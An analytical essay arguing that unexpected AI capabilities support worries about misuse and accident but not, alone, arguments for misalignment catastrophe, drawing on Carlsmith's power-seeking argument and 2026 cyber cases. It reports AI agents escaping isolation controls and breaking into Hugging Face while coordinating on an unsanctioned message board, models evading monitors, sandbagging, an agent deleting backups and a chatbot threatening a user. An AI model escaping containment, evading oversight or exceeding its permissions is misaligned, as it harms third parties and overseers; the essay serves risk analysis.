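# Why Unexpected AI Capabilities Alone Do Not Establish the Case for Misalignment Catastrophe

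## What the misalignment argument claims and the terms it uses

AI misalignment is a conflict between what an AI system tends to do and what its developers intend. Since the 2000s, a number of researchers have argued that misalignment in a capable enough system could end in catastrophe, up to humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Their arguments often include the claim that advanced systems will surprise their developers, whether in what they can do or in what they tend to do with their abilities. Writers often fail to distinguish these two kinds of surprise. On one view, they should, because only surprising tendencies support an argument from misalignment, while unexpected abilities alone support worries about misuse (people deliberately using a system to cause harm) and accidents (unintended harm from error, ignorance or breakdown).

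In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had almost never built a working attack by itself. In one test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also saw the model carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, where evaluators explicitly directed it to attack and gave it network access.

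In July, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skill got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Mythos Preview showed much the same skill, but it had been asked to carry out its attacks, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

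### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out one of the most explicit versions of the misalignment argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They are advanced in that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They are planning systems because they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They are strategically aware if those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

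Most of Carlsmith's steps are easy to classify by their wording as claims about capability (what a system can do) or disposition (what it tends to do), though he does not label them that way.

| Step | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Mostly capability |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | The developers, not the systems |
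| Difficulty of alignment | APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Disposition |
| Deployment and harm | Some deployed systems meet situations in which they do seek power, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | Disposition, with enough capability to do the damage |
| Scaling to disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Both, and also how well people respond |
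| Catastrophe | That loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential. | A judgement of value |

The steps on difficulty and on harm apply only to systems that seek power "because of problems with" their objectives. This qualification makes the argument about misalignment, since without it the steps would also cover a system that accumulated power by mistake.

Feasibility is only "mostly" about capability because Carlsmith's second property, planning, already includes a fact about behaviour. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it makes the plan to promote its own objectives. Carlsmith repeats in a later essay that a model might be able to plan even though no planning process drives its outputs. He adds conditions there that skill alone cannot meet. The system has to care, at least a little, about outcomes in the world, and over a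 long enough period for power to be worth having. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, gains little by hacking into extra computers. Going rogue also has to look better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative.

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith assigned a probability of about 65% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and about 5% to all six premises being true. Together, these figures imply a probability of roughly 8% that the other five premises are true if APS systems are feasible. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith stresses that the estimates are rough and subjective, but anyone who accepts them could be certain that APS systems are feasible and still think the catastrophe unlikely.

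Power-seeking here means that a system tries to gain or keep control over resources, people or its own operation in ways its developers did not intend. Not all misaligned behaviour is power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because its objectives are faulty, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the system does not try to acquire more computers or stop anyone from replacing it, so its operators can notice the fault and fix it. Carlsmith connects faulty objectives to power-seeking through instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for very many final goals.

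### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a system can reliably do, whether someone directs it or it directs itself. A disposition is what a system tends to do with its capabilities, including any goals it pursues. People who test AI systems usually say "propensity" instead of "disposition".

The difference shows up in how one would measure each. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in the theory of testing, which gives the probability that a system succeeds at a task:

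$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success rises with ability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity doesn't work like that, because a system can have too much of it as well as too little. So the researchers multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

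$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In the second formula, $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If the upper limit $b_u$ goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, this formula reduces to the first. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15 against $10 and $5. A reckless system picks the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and both can choose wrongly even if they are good at arithmetic.

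Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models and four tendencies, including risk aversion and a willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Capability and propensity together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies tested are much milder than a desire for power, so the result is little evidence about catastrophe, but it supports treating capability and propensity as separate quantities. The researchers also criticise existing propensity tests for often mixing up the two when the test situations vary in difficulty. A model that never deceives anyone in such a test may be honest, or it may be bad at deceiving.

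The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats capabilities and propensities as separate inputs to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In language models, capabilities and propensities can still be hard to tell apart, partly because a model that fails a test may be unable to pass it or may be "sandbagging", performing below its real ability.

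### What makes behaviour misaligned

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. If a system designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it mispredicts a share price, the loss is unintended. Carlsmith does not count this as misaligned behaviour, because the system was trying to make money and failed through a lack of competence. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target rather than a nuclear plant melting down, and to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

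Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, draws nearly the same line with a shorter definition. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called a system aligned when it is trying to do what its user wants it to do, and misaligned when it is not, regardless of how well it succeeds. Carlsmith points out that, under this definition, the system does not have to want the same things as its user, which people sometimes overlook. It has to form a hypothesis about what the user wants and act on that. A shopping assistant that buys apples because it wrongly concludes that its user wants them, when the user wanted oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned in Christiano's sense.

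Christiano's definition concerns what a system is trying to do, while Carlsmith's concerns how it behaves in response to inputs. Carlsmith's definition allows for degrees. A system is "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would lead it to misaligned behaviour, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will in fact receive would do so. A system can therefore behave well for years without being fully aligned, because it has not yet received an input that would lead it to misaligned behaviour.

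Both definitions depend on distinguishing a bad objective from a bad belief, and Carlsmith admits he has no rigorous account of how to do that. The distinction is not entirely clear even in the stock-market case, because given the system's false beliefs about prices, its owner would have been better off if it had been trying to *lose* money. So in one sense the system was trying to do something its owner did not want, and calling it aligned requires some common sense about what the owner had in mind.

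Real cases raise the same difficulty. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its model Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after being told it was in a simulation without internet access. If Claude believed this, it was mistaken about where it was, and there may have been nothing wrong with its objectives. If it realized the systems were real and continued anyway, the problem was its objectives. The harm to the systems' owners could be the same in either case.

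### Specified, intended and foreseen goals

The term "unexpected goal" is ambiguous because developers can have three different goals in mind for a system. The specified goal is the one they write down or reward, the intended goal is the one they want it to have, and the foreseen goal is the one they predict it will have.

An agent in a boat-racing game shows the difference between specified, intended and foreseen behavior. OpenAI describes how the agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. The specified goal was to score points by hitting targets, but the intended goal was to finish the race. The developers presumably expected the agent to do both by hitting targets on its way to the finish. Its looping met the specified goal, but they neither intended it nor, presumably, foresaw it. If someone on the team had spotted the loophole beforehand and the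 team had gone ahead anyway, they would have foreseen the looping without intending it, and the agent would have been just as misaligned.

Developers can also intend something without foreseeing it. Carlsmith gives the example, which he credits to David Roodman, of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its designers did not foresee its every move, but at a higher level they did intend it to play well. A surprising move was not evidence that AlphaGo had a goal other than winning.

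In the same footnote, Carlsmith admits that some cases are hard to classify. A designer may think it quite likely that a system will seek power in ways the designer does not want, and deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as unintended rather than unforeseen, and concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". In other cases, the designers may have had no relevant intention. If an asteroid strikes, there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react as it does, because they never considered asteroids.

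### Whose surprise, and when

A surprise is the failure of an expectation that particular people held at a particular time. People who never considered a question had no expectation about it. If a team predicts that its agents will stay isolated from one another and then finds them exchanging messages, it learns that its way of predicting them is wrong somewhere. A team that never considered whether the agents might exchange messages learns only that it should have. The second team may be in just as much danger, but its oversight is weaker evidence that AI systems are unpredictable.

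The Hugging Face incident shows why it matters who was surprised and when. According to OpenAI, one of its internal teams saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand what the messages between agents meant. The company repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, which suggests somebody expected the controls to hold. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of this kind and failed to act on them. "The developers were surprised" is therefore probably true of some people at OpenAI in July, but much less true of the team that had been watching the agents in May.

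A capability surprise occurs when a system can do something its developers did not expect, and a disposition surprise occurs when it tends to do, or pursues, something they did not expect. The published evidence that Mythos Preview was a capability surprise is thinner than it first appears. Carlini and colleagues recount that Anthropic had written only a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that was an assessment of Opus 4.6, not a forecast for its successor. The lack of explicit training does not settle the matter either, since a company can leave a skill untrained and still expect it to appear as its models get better at writing code. Establishing that the model's ability was a surprise in the strict sense would require knowing what Anthropic's staff expected before they ran the tests.

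## The argument that unexpected ability is not enough

Suppose that Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software really did surprise Anthropic's staff. They would then have a good reason to worry about criminals getting hold of the model. It is less obvious that they would have a new reason to worry about the model attacking someone on its own initiative, and a short argument concludes that they would not:

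1. A capability does harm only when someone or something directs it to a harmful result, on purpose or by mistake.
2. That direction comes from people who want the harm, from error or breakdown, or from the system's own dispositions.
3. If the system's dispositions are the ones its developers foresaw and accept, they do not direct it towards anything the developers reject.
4. A capability surprise, taken alone, leaves the system's dispositions as the developers foresaw and accepted them.
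5. A capability surprise alone therefore supports an argument from misuse or accident, but not one from misalignment.

Much of this argument is true by definition. A capability has no effect unless something directs it, and the claim about foreseen and accepted dispositions follows from the meaning of misalignment. Acceptance matters as much as foresight, because developers may foresee a tendency, dislike it and release the system anyway.

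The list of sources that direction can come from is more open to dispute, because more than one source can contribute to the same harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to speed up a slow server, whatever it takes, and the agent deletes the backups to free space. The user's instruction was careless, which looks like an error. But a more cautious agent would have left the backups alone, so this agent's tendency to take drastic steps also contributed. Cases like this don't refute the list, but they make it hard to say which kind of risk a particular harm belongs to.

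The harm itself may not show that a system was misaligned either. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen if someone instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good. Under the argument, this is misuse, even if the result looks just like a takeover by a misaligned system.

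The premise that a capability surprise alone leaves a system's dispositions unchanged is true only because "alone" limits it to an idealised case where nothing but capability changes. How often real surprises resemble that case is a substantive question. A more capable system might pursue a familiar goal by means nobody considered, or it might be able to gain power that would help with almost any goal. People who reject the argument mostly object to this premise.

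### The Giant Cheesecake Fallacy

The earliest clear precursor of this argument appears in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* by Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He imagines someone who reasons that more intelligent beings can bake larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could therefore bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether the superintelligence would want to bake any. He calls the mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, a leap from capability to actuality "without considering the necessary intermediate of motive".

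Yudkowsky applies this objection to predictions of both doom and utopia. One of his examples is the argument that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity, so nobody should build it. Another is that a powerful enough AI could develop medicines that save millions of lives, so somebody should build it. A third is that AI will be able to do every job better than people can, so people will have nothing left to do. In brackets, he adds the premise that each argument leaves out, which is that the AI would decide to do what it is able to do.

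Yudkowsky also finds the fallacy in a popular objection to his project of designing AI with good motives. The objection was that a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint its programmers had set. He replies that an AI's ability to change its motives does not give it a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

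Yudkowsky calls these arguments fallacious only when they stand without further support, and the same chapter warns that mistakenly believing an AI to be friendly is an obvious path to global catastrophe. His objection is that the arguments lack a premise, so their conclusion may still be true. A general claim about what "AIs" want cannot supply that premise. *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes asking "What will an Artificial Intelligence want?" as the natural next mistake, because possible AI designs differ too much to share an answer. The missing premise has to be about a particular system or a particular way of building systems.

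Yudkowsky thought his own distinction between capability and motive was useful but anthropomorphic, because it borrows a picture of human minds. He preferred the term "optimisation process", meaning a system that steers the world into a small set of outcomes, which he called its target. In *Reply to AIRisk*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2006) disputed other parts of the chapter but saw the same separation of motives from means in reinforcement learning. In this method, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a reward. The programmer picks the reward, and the learning algorithm finds ways to get it.

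That separation exists in the programmer's design but may not carry over to what training produces. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still find its way around the level, but the reward hadn't determined what it would use that skill for.

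### Four combinations of surprise

Developers may or may not have foreseen a system's capability, and may or may not have foreseen its disposition. Each of the four combinations has its own typical risk.

| | Disposition foreseen and accepted | Disposition not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Capability foreseen | A translation program translates about as well as its makers expected. The risk is misuse or accident of a kind they can plan for. | A chatbot threatens its users. The risk is misalignment, within abilities the developers know about. |
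| Capability not foreseen | Mythos Preview can exploit flaws in major operating systems when a user asks it to. The risk is misuse or accident that nobody has prepared for. | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. The risk is misalignment, with abilities that the safeguards were not built to contain. |

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Any developer of language models knew that these models could write such a sentence. Assuming nobody had predicted the incident, the surprise was that the chatbot wrote this to a user who presumably hadn't asked for it.

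Both entries in the bottom row are rough, since it is unclear how much Mythos Preview's skill surprised Anthropic, and OpenAI was testing its agents for hacking skill, so it expected some. Unforeseen dispositions also aren't necessarily bad. If a model turns out more honest than its developers predicted, they were wrong about its dispositions but have no new reason to fear it.

Common ways of sorting AI risks can hide the difference between the two columns. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people often divide these risks by intent, into accident and misuse. Misalignment then counts as an accident, like software that breaks, because no human wanted the harm. The paper also divides risks by competence, separating models that succeed at something people do not want from models that fail at something people do want. Using both divisions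 identifies misalignment as competent behaviour whose harm no person intended.

### The argument in probabilities

The risk of catastrophe from a misaligned system is a product of three probabilities:

$$\text{risk} = P(C) \times P(D \mid C) \times P(F \mid C, D)$$

Here $C$ means that the system is capable of causing a catastrophe, $D$ that it is disposed to do so against its developers' intentions, and $F$ that safeguards fail to stop it. The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability that the system is disposed to cause a catastrophe if it is capable of causing one. The figures below are invented to show how the factors interact and are not estimates.

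| | Capable | Disposed, if capable | Safeguards fail, if both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any surprise | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Capability surprise | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00045 |
| Capability and disposition surprise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Capability surprise, no such disposition | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The capability surprise multiplies the risk by nine, and the disposition surprise then multiplies it by another 200. If there is no chance of a harmful disposition, the system's ability makes no difference to this risk. A capability surprise might also raise the third factor, the chance that the safeguards fail, because developers may have built them for a weaker system. If the safeguards were certain to fail, the risk in the second row would double to 0.0009, but the risk in the last row would still be zero.

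Despite these figures, a capability surprise can raise the risk a great deal. Suppose the developers had put the chance that the system was capable of causing a catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance that it would be disposed to cause one if capable at 0.2. If the safeguards have a 0.5 chance of failing, the risk is one in ten million. If the developers then discover that the system is very probably capable, and raise that probability to 0.9, the risk rises to 0.09 without any surprise about dispositions. The capability surprise accounts for the increase, but the resulting risk is this high only because the developers already thought a bad disposition was fairly likely.

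Other researchers also hold that loss of control requires several conditions together. The *International AI Safety Report* explicitly states that capabilities are not enough, and that loss of control also requires a harmful propensity and an enabling environment. The enabling environment, which partly overlaps with $F$, depends on the importance of the systems the AI works with, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI agents, likewise describes loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

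Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar combination of conditions in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They scored 13 language models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. The product correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model failed across 400 simulated test cases. The correlation was weaker (0.57) for individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. For example, GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although their capabilities were similar.

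This is moderate support for multiplying. The researchers counted a test as a failure only if the model completed the harmful task and also escaped the monitor's notice, which favored scores that included evasion. They also attributed the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to evasion rather than motive. Some of the scenarios also supplied the motive. In one, the model's instructions told it to save a hidden copy of some attack code before deleting the original. A model that does this is obeying somebody, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment.

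### Whether dispositions stay put

A capability surprise can create a new misalignment risk if learning of the capability changes the second factor. That factor is already conditional on the system being capable, so a perfectly consistent forecaster who learned only that the system was capable would not change it. But real developers have usually watched weaker systems and assumed that stronger ones would behave the same way, and they have to re-examine that assumption when a much stronger system arrives. They may also learn more than just that the system is capable. If a skill appears that nobody trained for, then training has effects that the developers can't predict, and these could include unwanted tendencies.

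Some evidence suggests that capability and disposition can vary separately. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge differed systematically in their attitudes to risk across three tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models towards a tendency or its opposite, then tested them on easy questions so that the answers would reflect the tendency more than the ability. In both studies, dispositions differed while abilities stayed roughly level, but the argument requires that abilities can jump without a change in dispositions.

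More direct evidence from Huang and colleagues counts against this argument. They compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that reason at length before answering with versions that do not. The reasoning versions were more capable and showed stronger misaligned motives. The comparison covers one family of models and one way of adding ability, so it does not prove that capability and misalignment always rise together. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI models scheme against their developers, treats the relationship between capability and propensity as unknown and recommends testing for each separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes in risk assessment the study of "how often and why" systems use capabilities that undermine control. For now, it is reasonable to treat capability and propensity as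 separate when comparing existing models, but much riskier to assume that the next model will keep the dispositions of the last one.

*Lessons from a Chimp* accepts that a system able to cause a catastrophe is a risk, but considers the risk "of a different order" if the system has no propensity to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant system what to do. This reasoning is correct about misalignment but less reassuring about misuse, since a fully compliant system would also obey a terrorist.

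A better reply is that developers who have only just discovered what a system can do are unlikely to know what it will tend to do. They can't justify an estimate like 0.001, and something like 0.2 might be more honest. I think this is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify inferring misalignment from ability.

 The worry now rests on a premise about dispositions, which is that nobody knows what they are.

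### A test for arguments from surprise

Readers can use this argument to test any text that infers catastrophe from unexpected abilities. They can assume that the system has only the dispositions its developers foresaw and accept, keep all its surprising abilities, and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the case is about misuse or accident, even if it is presented as one about misalignment. Otherwise, the case depends on a claim about dispositions, and readers can look for that claim and the evidence for it.

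Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarise a common worry in *AI Safety*. An AI with superhuman capacities could use them to achieve any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity, so superintelligence could easily lead to Armageddon through misalignment or misuse. Suppose we test this worry by holding the system's dispositions fixed. The system still has the capacities, and a malicious or careless user could still give it a terrible goal, so the worry about misuse remains. But the summary doesn't support the worry about misalignment, because it gives no reason to expect the system to have such a goal unless somebody supplies it.

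AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a fuller version of the case for existential risk ("x-risk"), with separate premises about goals. One is that useful goals that would not lead to extinction are hard to find. Another is that even if people found acceptable goals, they would struggle to give them to a powerful system. Holding dispositions fixed removes both premises, so the conclusion no longer follows. This version is therefore a real misalignment argument, and its strength depends on those premises.

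The test also applies to experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* discusses a study in which models did badly on questions about hazardous knowledge after researchers instructed them to. A model whose only relevant disposition is to follow instructions would produce the same result. The study therefore shows that models can hide what they know when told to, but it does not show whether they tend to do so unasked.

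The test holds fixed everything a system tends to do, not just its stated goal. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might make money for the company for a while, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The company chose the goal and so foresaw it, but if it expected ordinary salesmanship and got a campaign for political influence, it was still wrong about what the system would tend to do. A critic can object that this makes the test too easy for the argument to pass, because almost any harmful thing a capable system does unprompted will count as a disposition that somebody failed to foresee.

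## Misuse and accident: the risks that unexpected abilities do support

An argument from misuse also needs a premise about dispositions, but the dispositions are those of people, and history shows that some people want to kill on a huge scale. The scientist Michael Nielsen gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. After failing to win political power, its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. But the cult was not very good at using its weapons, and its attacks killed dozens.

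A rough model shows what a more capable AI system could change:

$$\text{expected number of successful attacks} = N \times m \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of people with access to the system, $m$ is the share of them who want to use it for mass harm, and $s$ is the chance that each of those people succeeds. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people have access and one in a million of them, or 100 people, want to cause mass harm. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If the system turns out to be far more capable than its developers thought, and the chance is really 1 in 10, the expected number is 10. The system has the same dispositions in both cases and helps whoever asks.

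The developers' ignorance makes this worse, because they decided how many people to give access to when they believed that $s$ was tiny.

### The Unexpected Capabilities Problem

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) start their case for regulating the most capable AI models from what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem: dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, and developers may fail to detect them both before and after release.

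One reason is that a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, while particular skills can improve suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, but the problem doesn't depend on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything it might be able to do. Its abilities can also grow after release, when customers train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools. Users discovered, for example, that models solved some problems much better when told to reason step by step. A developer could therefore test a model carefully at release and still be wrong about what it will do a year later.

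Anderljung and colleagues combine this with two other problems. The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that the model will read. The Proliferation Problem is that models spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one was cheap, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA that February, and within a week users had posted it on several websites.

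Each problem makes the others worse. A developer can't design a safeguard specifically for an ability it doesn't know about. If it publishes the model openly, it may learn that it should have kept the model private only when nobody can take back the copies. In the formula above, the developer no longer controls $N$ by the time somebody measures $s$.

Even a perfectly obedient model that wanted nothing would pose all three problems. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly describe the harms as coming from misuse or accident. But they also note in a footnote that systems with both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users could be extremely hard to control.

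### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought released models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Claude Mythos Preview is a good reason to think this has changed.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's skill at attacking software to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at repairing software, so developers who want that ability will find it hard to avoid the ability to attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete, working attack. In a thousand runs costing less than $20,000 in total, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

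In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on 898 known flaws in widely used software, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview turned the intended flaw into a working attack 157 times, a large improvement over Opus 4.6, which did so 15 times.

Independent tests also showed that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any puzzles at that level. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts,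 and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it was inside, which is still worrying because many real networks are like this.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that it restricted access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. In the formula, Project Glasswing reduces both $N$ and $m$, but probably not for long. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected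 models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an industry letter whose signatories predicted that attacks using AI would become more numerous and more complicated.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI had a threshold for this ability, so it had at least considered that a model might acquire it, but it still responded much as Anthropic had. This suggests that the case for restricting access depends on what the model can do, and that surprise matters mainly because it leaves people less time to prepare.

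### How much of a surprise the skills were

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, but people outside the company have speculated that it may have trained the model to attack software. Attacks suit reinforcement learning because a program can automatically check whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Mythos Preview also improved much more at cybersecurity than at most other things, which looks more like the result of targeted training than of general progress. The difference between the two accounts may be small, though, because intensive training on ordinary programming teaches a model much of what an attacker needs to know.

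If the suspicion is right, Mythos Preview is a poor example of an unexpected capability, but it still illustrates the risk of misuse well. That risk may be more alarming in this case, since other developers could copy the training.

A separate dispute is about whether Anthropic exaggerated the skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also mentions a later AI Security Institute result in which Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, after initially failing. So the model was much better than its predecessors at turning known flaws into attacks.

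It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

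Someone who had extended the trend line at the start of 2026 would have expected this level of skill around November, roughly seven months after it arrived. Getting the date wrong is a much smaller mistake than failing to foresee the ability at all, but it could still harm a hospital or a bank that takes a year to update its software.

### Attacks on cryptography

The flaws in these tests were mostly programmers' mistakes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on the mathematics of encryption itself. One target was HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, Mythos Preview found an attack that reduced the expected work of recovering the smallest type of key from $2^{64}$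 steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its larger keys remained impractical to break.

The other main target was a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster, although the attack is still far too demanding to carry out. The model's first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so do not try. After this and a few more prompts, the model found the new attack within days. A tester who had accepted the first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability, which makes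 this a small example of the Unexpected Capabilities Problem.

The findings announced in December concern cryptography that people do use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for withstanding quantum computers do not have them. US security agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier. The National Security Agency also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to quantum-resistant encryption faster (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

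The two companies test for this ability on purpose, and it is unclear how much the results surprised them. They have restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened safeguards against the models helping with new attacks. They are also moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. All of these measures make sense even if the models have no objectionable goals, because people could misuse the findings.

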